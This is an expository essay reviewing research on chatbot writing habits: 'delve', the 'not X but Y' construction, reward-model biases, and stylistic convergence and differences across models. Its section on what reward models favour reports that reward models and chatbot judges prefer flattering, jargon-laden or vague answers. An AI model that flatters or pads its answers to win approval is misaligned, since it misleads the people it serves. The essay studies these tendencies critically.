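A popular explanation is that "delve" is more common in the English of Nigeria or Kenya, and that raters there rewarded answers that sounded natural to them. Juzek and Ward attribute the idea to a 2024 article by Alex Hern in *The Guardian*. It is partly plausible because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers to make ChatGPT less toxic. But identifying toxic text is a different job from choosing the better of two answers, and companies rarely disclose who compares the answers.

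There is little direct evidence on dialect. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of these collections have only about a million words. In the study's news collection, all forms of "delve" occur about four times per million words, so a country where people used the word twice as often might have eight or nine examples instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. The search is evidence against a very large difference between dialects, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

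The 2025 experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Most participants were African, but there was no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so the slight preference could be one that English speakers share everywhere. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. One is that the models may have sped up an ordinary change between generations, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. The other is that hurried raters skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. This second explanation would also explain a preference for rare words, which typicality bias doesn't.

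Two other findings fit poorly with a simple dialect explanation. First, the words the models overused changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A dialect doesn't change in two years, though the workforce might have. Second, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares GPT-4.1-mini's continuations of news sentences with human ones and reports convergence across languages. A regional habit of English would not directly produce that, although a preference learned in English could carry over into other languages. A proper test would show the same pairs to raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago, include enough people of different ages, and put only some of them under time pressure.

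### What reward models favour

A reward model can exaggerate raters' tastes or get them wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to include more of it, keeping everything else as similar as possible. In the paper's example about exercise, the plain answer mentions "healthy blood pressure" and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

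Four reward models, three chatbots acting as judges, and three people per pair chose between the two versions. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the people 39.4% of the time. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% of the time on lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did. A chatbot that answers everything in bullet points may therefore have learned what raters wanted, at least when they saw one answer at a time. The chatbot judges favoured flattery especially strongly, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

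All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 2,500 of these comparisons and looked at those where only one of the two answers had a given feature. The answer with a list won 65.5% of the time, and the answer with jargon won 54.4%. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a much stronger preference.

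To see whether different data would change this, they trained the reward models further on comparisons in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, padding or another of the features. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose by 3.8 for flattery and 4.7 for lists. So training data can correct some of these preferences, although the experiment doesn't prove that the original imbalance created them. For every feature except vagueness, the people in the study lived in the United States or Britain. If the raters behind Skywork came from elsewhere, part of the gap may come from different preferences between the two groups of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise because jargon is easier to notice when it is the only difference between two answers.

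Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers by 24 models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. If $s_m$ is the log-probability per byte of text under model $m$, its distinctive style is the part that the other models don't share:

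$$\Delta s_m=s_m-\underset{k\neq m}{\mathrm{median}}\;s_k.$$

A high $\Delta s_m$ means that an answer is unusually natural for model $m$. The average correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but for each reward model it reached 0.2 to 0.4 with some individual models. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, so reward models penalise some styles and favour others. Correlations of that size would mean that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in the answers' rankings.

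This doesn't prove a bias, because if one model writes better answers than the rest, a reward model that judged only quality would also favour text resembling that model's. Fein and colleagues think the reward models learned to recognise styles that are common in public preference data. They didn't train a chatbot on the scores, so we don't know how much of this preference a chatbot would pick up. But if reward models favour text that sounds like an earlier chatbot's, a word like "underscore" could persist without any rater liking it.

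### The decline of "delve"

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain each word.

| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
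| showcasing | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| underscoring | 0.4 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 17.2 |

The frequency of "delve" fell by more than half in a year but was still about four times its level before ChatGPT. Of the 80 terms in the study, 30 became less common in 2025, while "underscores" and "underscoring" kept rising.

Authors caused some of the decline. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) cites earlier work showing that "delve" fell in papers after it became notorious in early 2024, while other chatbot words kept rising, as one would expect if people were deleting the word they had heard about. In astronomy papers written with a model's help, the excess of chatbot words more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

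The models' vocabulary changed too. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts. The newer models had stopped using both "delve" and "intricate", though the paper shows this in a graph without giving rates. Nobody outside the companies knows whether developers removed the words deliberately or raters began to mark them down. Juzek and Ward mention both possibilities for GPT-4o-mini.

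Scientific preprints still used chatbots' favoured words at a raised rate in 2025, when "delve" was already in decline. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks 20 of these words in the main text of preprints. Their combined rate rose from 0.110% in 2015 to 0.254% in 2025.

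## The "not X but Y" construction

A model can stop overusing a word such as "delve" within a version or two, but a sentence frame works with any vocabulary. One of the best-known frames in chatbot prose denies one thing to assert another. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Variants include "It's not X, it's Y", "not only X but Y", "X, not Y" and "X rather than Y".

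The construction resembles figures from classical rhetoric. Boggia uses the Greek term epanorthosis (*correctio* in Latin) for when a speaker goes back to strengthen, soften or retract something they just said. Cicero does this when he says that the conspirator Catiline lives, then corrects himself: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The linguist Colin Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, calls the chatbot's version antithesis, the pairing of opposed ideas in parallel grammar, as in Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you". Antithesis seems the better fit, because Cicero corrects his own words, whereas nobody in Boggia's example had called the journey a mere course.

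### When a denial is useful

A denial helps when the reader might otherwise believe the thing denied. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", about a slow computer. If the user has just upgraded the processor (the CPU) and seen no improvement, the denial explains why. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the sentence introduces a possibility only to reject it. If the answer has already ruled the processor out, the denial is repetition.

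They sorted 307 uses of the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in answers by five commercial chatbots, and 33 uses in human texts.

| Use | Chatbots | People |
|---|---|---|
| The denial is needed | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Nothing had raised X | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| The text had already settled the point | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| False, misattributed or not a real contrast | 2.0% | 3.0% |

One answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, denies that the title matters "because he finally won", which nobody had claimed. Few of the chatbots' uses of the construction were wrong, but about half were unnecessary. The chatbots also used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human writers.

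The human data in both comparisons is limited. The human texts contained only 38 uses of the construction, five of which didn't qualify for sorting, and they answered different questions from the chatbots' texts. Sorting the uses into categories also involves judgement. A model assigned the labels, and two people with a background in linguistics who separately sorted 100 of the cases agreed on 77.

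### Claude and human writers in seven genres

Boggia asked three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) for short English texts, using prompts that never mentioned rhetoric. A program then searched these texts and human-written ones for "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
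| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essay | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

The models use the construction more than people do in oratory and less in informal answers, and only these two differences are significant at the usual 0.05 level. In oratory, Haiku matched the human rate, while Sonnet reached 37 and Opus 46. Boggia concludes that the models overuse the construction where it flatters an audience and underuse it where a person would qualify a claim.

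These conclusions rest on little text. Claude's figures come from 17 to 28 passages per genre, each a few hundred words long, so the rate of 1.3 in informal answers represents only one or two instances. Boggia didn't correct for testing seven genres at once, and acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction. Some of the human texts are also old, so their differences from Claude's may partly reflect when they were written. The speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson, Theodore Roosevelt and others, the fiction is by Conan Doyle, and the only argumentative work is Mill's *On Liberty*.

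The search program may distort the results even more. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, but not the English one. Genuine corrections made up 82% of the Italian version's hits in model text but only 17% in human text, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English version made errors at the same rates, which is a rough assumption, the true rates in argument would be about 18 for Claude and 3 for people, a sixfold gap. The gap would be about elevenfold in oratory and would nearly disappear in informal answers. So Boggia's table may hide a general overuse, though the Italian check covered only 26 passages of model text.

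### A twelvefold gap

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing company Graphite, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "corrective framing" 12 times as often as human writers do. Boggia's ratios are much smaller, but the two studies use different baselines, models and definitions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Druck's human baseline is 10,000 pre-ChatGPT web articles on the same topics as the model's articles. In Boggia's table, the human rate per 10,000 words ranges from 1.2 in encyclopedias to 17.2 in Mill. A model that used the construction 24 times per 10,000 words would use it 1.4 times as often as Mill and 20 times as often as encyclopedias. Ordinary web articles are probably closer to encyclopedias than to Mill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude also come from different companies and had different post-training.

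The definition may matter as much. Druck counted "rather than", "not just", "not simply" and "does not", while Boggia didn't count "rather than". The figure of 12 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra writes "not X but Y" 12 times as often as people.

### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the forms separately in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. They compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026, all in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language models. The table again gives uses per 10,000 words.

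| Form | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X rather than Y | 1.34 | 9.93 |
| X, not Y | 0.49 | 2.01 |
| not X but Y | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| not only X but Y | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| instead of | 1.65 | 1.05 |

"Rather than" became seven times as common, while the two forms that Boggia also counted rose only modestly. A study limited to those two would have missed most of the change. Raw counts understate the rise of "X, not Y", because only 38% of the 2019 matches were genuine, compared with 94% in 2026. The corrected increase is about tenfold.

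Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers a model wrote, so Zamaraeva and colleagues also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of published ones. With 2019 titles, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.8 times per 10,000 words, slightly less than the 1.1 in the original papers. GPT-5.6-sol used it 16.2 times and GPT-6-sol 19.8 times. On a smaller set of titles, three Claude models ranged from 7.2 to 8.9. The rate therefore varies widely, even between models from one company.

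Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses from published papers as annoying or legitimate without knowing which year each came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying. The other found none of the 2019 uses and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both.

Even a low rate of annoyance adds up over a paper. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

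$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The median 2026 paper uses the construction six times. At the first reader's annoyance rate of 11.5% per use, such a paper has a 52% chance of annoying that reader at least once.

The annoying uses tended to praise the authors' choice and disparage the alternative, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Other people were also more likely to judge the rejected alternative in these uses a straw man, a position no competent researcher would defend, though they disagreed about which alternatives were straw men. Disavowals, in which authors decline to make a stronger claim for their own work, were also annoying, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate set of uses, including some from papers written by GPT models, disavowals annoyed one reader 52% of the time and the other 21%, compared with 9% and 5% for other uses.

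### Where the habit might come from

Boggia suggests that models picked up the construction from the advertising copy and motivational posts in their training text. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how often such texts use it, and Boggia had no human promotional texts to compare with Claude's. GPT-4o presumably learned from similar web text to later models, yet it used "rather than" no more often than people did in 2019. Web prose could therefore be the source of the pattern without being the reason newer models use it so often.

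Boggia considers raters the more likely main cause, because they tend to prefer answers that sound confident. This argument extends Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked directly at preference data and found that, after adjusting for length, an answer containing "rather than" had 1.24 and 1.37 times the odds of being preferred in two datasets with human raters. In two datasets with GPT judges, the figures were 0.99 and 1.09. The results for "not X but Y" were less consistent: 1.06 and 1.25 with human raters, and 0.94 and 0.81 with GPT judges.

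Comparisons of whole answers can't isolate the effect of one clause, so they also tested four reward models on pairs of nearly identical sentences. One sentence in each pair kept its original "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with an equally long clause that had no contrast. Each model scored the original higher in about 70% of pairs. All four models came from one family, and the replacement clauses may have been less informative in other ways.

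Peng and colleagues tested whether automatic judges' preferences depend on whether a denial is needed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared each original answer with a version that kept only Y, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. The average was 0.632 when the denial was needed and 0.630 when nothing had raised X. In one comparison of the Messi commentary, the judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker and also didn't depend on whether the denial was needed. Training on judgements like these would encourage the construction even where there is nothing to deny.

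Whether such training produced the habit is much less certain. Neither Boggia nor Zamaraeva and colleagues tested a base model, and no published study seems to have compared base and tuned models on the English construction. Peng and colleagues made that comparison in Mandarin, with five families of open models. The construction became more common in all seven of the changes they could measure, five from a base model to supervised fine-tuning and two from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. But the increases were only 0.02 to 0.17 uses per 10,000 characters, while the commercial chatbots ranged from 1.1 to 3.1 uses per 10,000. Excluding unfinished answers turned one of the increases into a decrease.

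The preference data for two of these families doesn't explain much either. Preferred answers contained the construction slightly more often than rejected ones, but the difference was no longer clear after adjustment for length and the share of Chinese text. In English, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that Tülu 3 8B used "rather than" no more often after preference training or reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Open training recipes have therefore not reproduced the commercial models' habit, and the companies' own preference data is private.

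Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training for honesty plays a part, because disavowing a stronger claim is an easy way to sound careful. They tested this on answers that models from 2023 had written under randomly assigned instructions. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, but lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Training for honesty might have a different effect from instructing a model that has already been trained.

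Another proposed cause is that a model can't delete a token it has already generated, so any correction has to appear in the text. Boggia gives this a minor role because a well-trained model usually produces the intended word the first time. It also can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-6-sol differ so much, since all these models generate text this way. Rewriting doesn't reliably remove the construction. When GPT-5.6-sol revised its papers on the 2019 titles after a critical review, its rate of "rather than" rose from 16.2 to 19.8. GPT-6-sol's fell from 19.8 to 18.4, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 12.3 to 17.7. The reviews were about methods and didn't mention wording, so the models could have cut the phrases while revising but weren't asked to.

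### Bringing the rate down

Boggia tested several remedies in Italian, where Claude used the construction more often than in English. The simplest was a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid it.

| Genre | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% |

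The reduction in promotional text could easily be due to chance. Boggia puts the human rates in Italian at about 14 for oratory and 12 for argument, and concludes that the instruction brought the models roughly to the human level. This is true only of the models' average, since Sonnet's and Opus's rates fell to zero while Haiku's halved.

Boggia also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model, scale or remove. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot, supervised fine-tuning on 797 plainly worded texts cut the average rate from 75.4 to 1.7. An earlier attempt using preference training on 570 pairs had raised it from 60.3 to 68.9. With the successful adapter at three-quarters strength, the rate in argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human figure. But scaling the adapter had erratic effects. At one-quarter strength, the rate in promotional text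 rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Each single-genre figure is based on only 12 texts, and Boggia didn't measure whether the adapter changed their meaning.

A blunter approach is to block the construction while the model is writing. *Antislop* (2025), a toolkit for suppressing overused phrases, includes search patterns for "it's not x, it's y". Such a ban also removes useful denials.

For that reason, Boggia's target is the human rate in each genre. A correction can carry an argument, and in the English texts people used the figure 14 times as often in argument as in encyclopedias. If $D_g$ is the model's rate in genre $g$ and $H_g$ is the human rate, the measure is

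$$\mathrm{EI}_g=\frac{D_g}{H_g},$$

and the aim is a value of 1. A single limit for all genres would be too strict for essays or too loose for encyclopedia entries.

The human rate is hard to establish, though. The Italian figure for argument comes from one author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria. If only 17% of the program's hits in that text are genuine, the true figure is closer to 2 than to 12. A model could also match the human rate exactly and still mostly deny claims that nobody had made.

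## How models from different companies sound alike and differ

Chatbots differ widely in how often they use phrases such as "rather than", yet many readers think they all sound alike. One 2025 study found that models from different companies give similar answers to open-ended questions. Another from the same year seems to support the opposite view, since it found that a classifier can nearly always tell which model wrote a text.

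### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They tested 100 of these on more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both models used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

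A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from the least similar models in the original study were therefore hardly more alike than answers that express different ideas.

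Schaeffer and colleagues still find some convergence. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so it reflects how much each model repeats itself more than how closely different companies' models agree. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither study compares the models with people. The researchers asked people online, but discarded the answers because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

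In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compares models without embeddings by asking them for single words. Each of 105 models answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak was the first tree that 31% of people named.

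The people were American students surveyed around 2004, and they listed as many examples as they could, so the conditions weren't identical. The gap is still large, and it is better evidence of agreement between companies than the embedding scores. It also fits the essay comparison, in which five chatbots mostly made the same main argument.

### Telling five chatbots apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On new answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the answers in different ways, training a new classifier each time, to find out which features distinguished the models.

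| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% |
| Layout only (headings, lists, bold and so on) | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the difference between models lies in how often they use particular words, because a classifier could still identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy after the words were shuffled. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less than the others. ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude often referred back to the prompt with "based on the text". The first token alone was enough to identify the model about 50% of the time.

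Sun and colleagues take the paraphrase and translation results as evidence that the models' answers also differ in meaning. This is plausible, but a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, layout and order of points, any of which might identify the model. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these clues, and the classifier was still right nearly three times as often as chance.

Some of the differences seem to exist before post-training. In a four-way test of telling smaller models apart, accuracy was 96.3% for tuned models and 87.3% for their base versions. But the two groups were given different prompts, so the gap is only a rough guide to what post-training adds.

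### Small differences that add up

A classifier doesn't need large differences, only consistent ones. In an invented example, two models always make the same argument but differ slightly in many habits, such as opening with "certainly". One model shows each habit in 60% of its answers and the other in 40%. A guess based on one habit is right 60% of the time. If the habits are independent, a majority vote over an odd number $n$ of them is right with probability

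$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

This comes to 85% for 25 habits and 98% for 101. Real habits overlap, so a classifier would need more of them. The answers could still have identical content.

The chatbots in Sun and colleagues' study shared a good deal of wording. On a measure of shared words from 0 to 1, two answers to the same prompt averaged 0.50 if they came from different chatbots and 0.66 if they came from the same chatbot.

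The linguist Karolina Rudnicka compares hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini, taken from a public collection, in Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*. ChatGPT used "glucose" more than twice as often as "sugar", and Gemini did the opposite. The phrase "high blood sugar" occurred 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

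Rudnicka also applied Burrows's Delta, which identifies authors by how often they use common words; a smaller Delta means a closer match. A random tenth of ChatGPT's texts had a Delta of 0.92 when compared with all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 when compared with Gemini's. A tenth of Gemini's texts had a Delta of 0.84 when compared with Gemini's texts and 1.45 when compared with ChatGPT's. Each sample was apparently part of the collection it matched, which would make the match look closer than it is, but the word counts don't have this problem.

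### Character names in fiction

Character names in stories are easy to count, and they show both how models agree and how they differ. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) analyses 44,782 stories written in English, Spanish, French and German by 20 models, some of them variants of one another. Most stories had to include five given objects. The paper measures repetition by the chance that two of a model's named characters, drawn at random, share a name. This is the coincidence measure $C$ from the artificial-language experiments, corrected for small samples. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six have different names, the chance is $(4\times 3)/(10\times 9)$, or 13%.

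When given no instructions about names, the models called 18% of the named characters in their English stories Elara. By comparison, Jacob, the most common name in the American register for 2008, made up 0.7% of the names there. The researchers then gave each model a list of its own 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The table shows the results for seven models, with the number of characters in about 200 stories in brackets.

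| Model | Commonest names | Chance of a match | Commonest names after the ban | Chance after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75), Elara (26) | 18.8% | Zorion (19), Thalric (19) | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74), Leo (24) | 15.1% | Zog (30), Zephyr (24) | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68), Elara (42) | 9.1% | Hemlock (44), Fitzwilliam (36) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19), Mara (9) | 3.8% | Rowan (6), Mara (4) | 0.6% |
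| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo (23), Elara (18) | 3.2% | Zephyr (21), Finn (16) | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30), Liora (16) | 3.2% | Veyra (42), Dravik (11) | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4), Wizard (3) | 2.8% | Zorvath (78), Zephyrine (73) | 8.1% |

Elara, Elias and Leo recur across companies, but each model uses them at its own rate, and only Gemma uses Tiber often. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found a similar pattern in 20,000 stories written without set objects. The most common name was Elias in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, while Claude's stories had the highest rate of lighthouses. Yet 88.3% of all the stories contained at least one of just 11 words, including those three names and "lighthouse".

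Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the result of the ban a balloon effect, because suppressing one set of names makes another more frequent. Ministral's new favourite was even more common than its old one. Llama, which rarely named its characters before the ban, began naming them and soon settled on two names. Across the other 19 models, however, the average chance of a match fell from about 7.2% to 1.6%, and new favourites offset less than a fifth of the reduction in the old ones. The bigger drawback may be that the names became odder. The share of English characters with a name found in the American register fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no clear difference.

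Even the substitutes overlapped across models. After the ban, Zephyr or a close variant was among the three most common names for five of the seven models in the table. Parikh found the same tendency with single words. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time.

The most effective method used verbalized sampling to get five sets of names, and rejected sets containing names common in the model's stories. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. Writing the story with blanks and asking for several sets achieved most of this reduction even without the rejection step.

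### Shared web text

Developers train their models on many of the same web pages, so the models may give similar answers even before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with base models from three developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B). They had each model complete a metaphor after the words "Sure! Happy to help." All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Each model's most common comparison for nostalgia was different. The answers varied more with a plainer prompt.

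Many of the shared answers therefore seem to come from web text, but how often a word occurs there doesn't explain which answer the models favour. In Parikh's census, the models' favourite was the answer most common in web text in only 14 of 96 categories. Hamilton and Mimno found "Elias" about four times per million words in the fiction they identified in OLMo 3's pretraining data, but 2,428 times per million in the models' stories. As with "delve", the favoured words may be common in the kind of text that a short request leads a model to produce, such as a writing exercise, but nobody has tested this on these prompts.

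Supervised fine-tuning then makes the most popular answers more common. In Parikh's tests of OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most popular one among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers per category, the base model already gave the most popular one the highest probability in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning didn't raise that figure.

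Fortier and colleagues added metaphors to a small fine-tuning set for Llama. A single example of an image the model already favoured made that image much more common. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, but five to seven copies did make the model use the comparison. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify an existing favourite but not introduce a new one. This holds only for rare examples, and commercial fine-tuning sets are large enough to repeat an idea many times.

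### Similar preferences and shared teachers

Companies might also train on similar preferences. In OLMo 3's post-training data, Hamilton and Mimno found their 11 words in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. These figures fit a preference for lighthouse stories, but the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If the rejected answers contain the words just as often, training on the pairs wouldn't make the model favour them. Preference training also had little effect in Parikh's results, raising OLMo 3.1 32B's match with the most popular answers only from 54% to 58% and slightly lowering Tülu 3 8B's.

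Jiang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that reward models could make answers less varied. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with people's ratings when the answers were of similar quality. But removing the best and worst answers lowers a correlation almost automatically, so the drop doesn't prove that reward models are especially poor at judging equally good answers.

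The best experimental evidence comes from training models on other models' outputs. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Training on the same model's answers can therefore make different companies' models sound alike, and training on different models' answers can give copies of one base model distinct styles. Olmo 3 is one example of a model trained on the outputs of several other developers' models.

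It is harder to tell how much the large companies' chatbots have learned from each other. When Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it labelled 82.8% as ChatGPT's. But the classifier could only output the names of models it was trained on, and ChatGPT may simply have been the closest to a common chatbot style.

### AI-written text on the web

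Models can also learn from each other indirectly, through chatbot text that people publish online. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through an open version of the Pangram detector. Common Crawl is a web archive that many developers use for pretraining. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

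The 35% is less certain as an estimate for all new pages. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot have a publication date, and they aren't a random sample. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those must be errors. The overall rise is much larger than that 1%, and familiar chatbot habits also became more common. On the dated pages, the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026.

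These figures describe the text available online, which differs from what developers train on. The study counted pages, whereas a model learns from tokens, and a developer may use older snapshots, remove suspected AI text or add books. Filtering could also raise the share of AI text, since the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4. The detector doesn't identify which model wrote a page, so the estimate can't show which models' habits are spreading.

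AI-written web pages in the training data are unlikely to be the main cause of the agreement that Jiang and colleagues found, because such pages were still rare when the models were trained. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, and Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on only 3.8% of .com pages from the first half of that year, including the detector's errors. A small share can still matter if it is the part of the web that most resembles a chatbot's answer. To measure the effect, researchers could train two models on the same recent snapshot of the web, with the AI-written pages removed for one.

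## Attempts to change the default voice

The newest chatbots have largely dropped the em dash and several other habits that readers associate with AI. Researchers can therefore check whether removing the best-known habits also makes the rest of a model's prose more like human writing. So far, one recent model has come closer to human word use than its predecessor, and another has moved further away.

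### Ten models on the same topics

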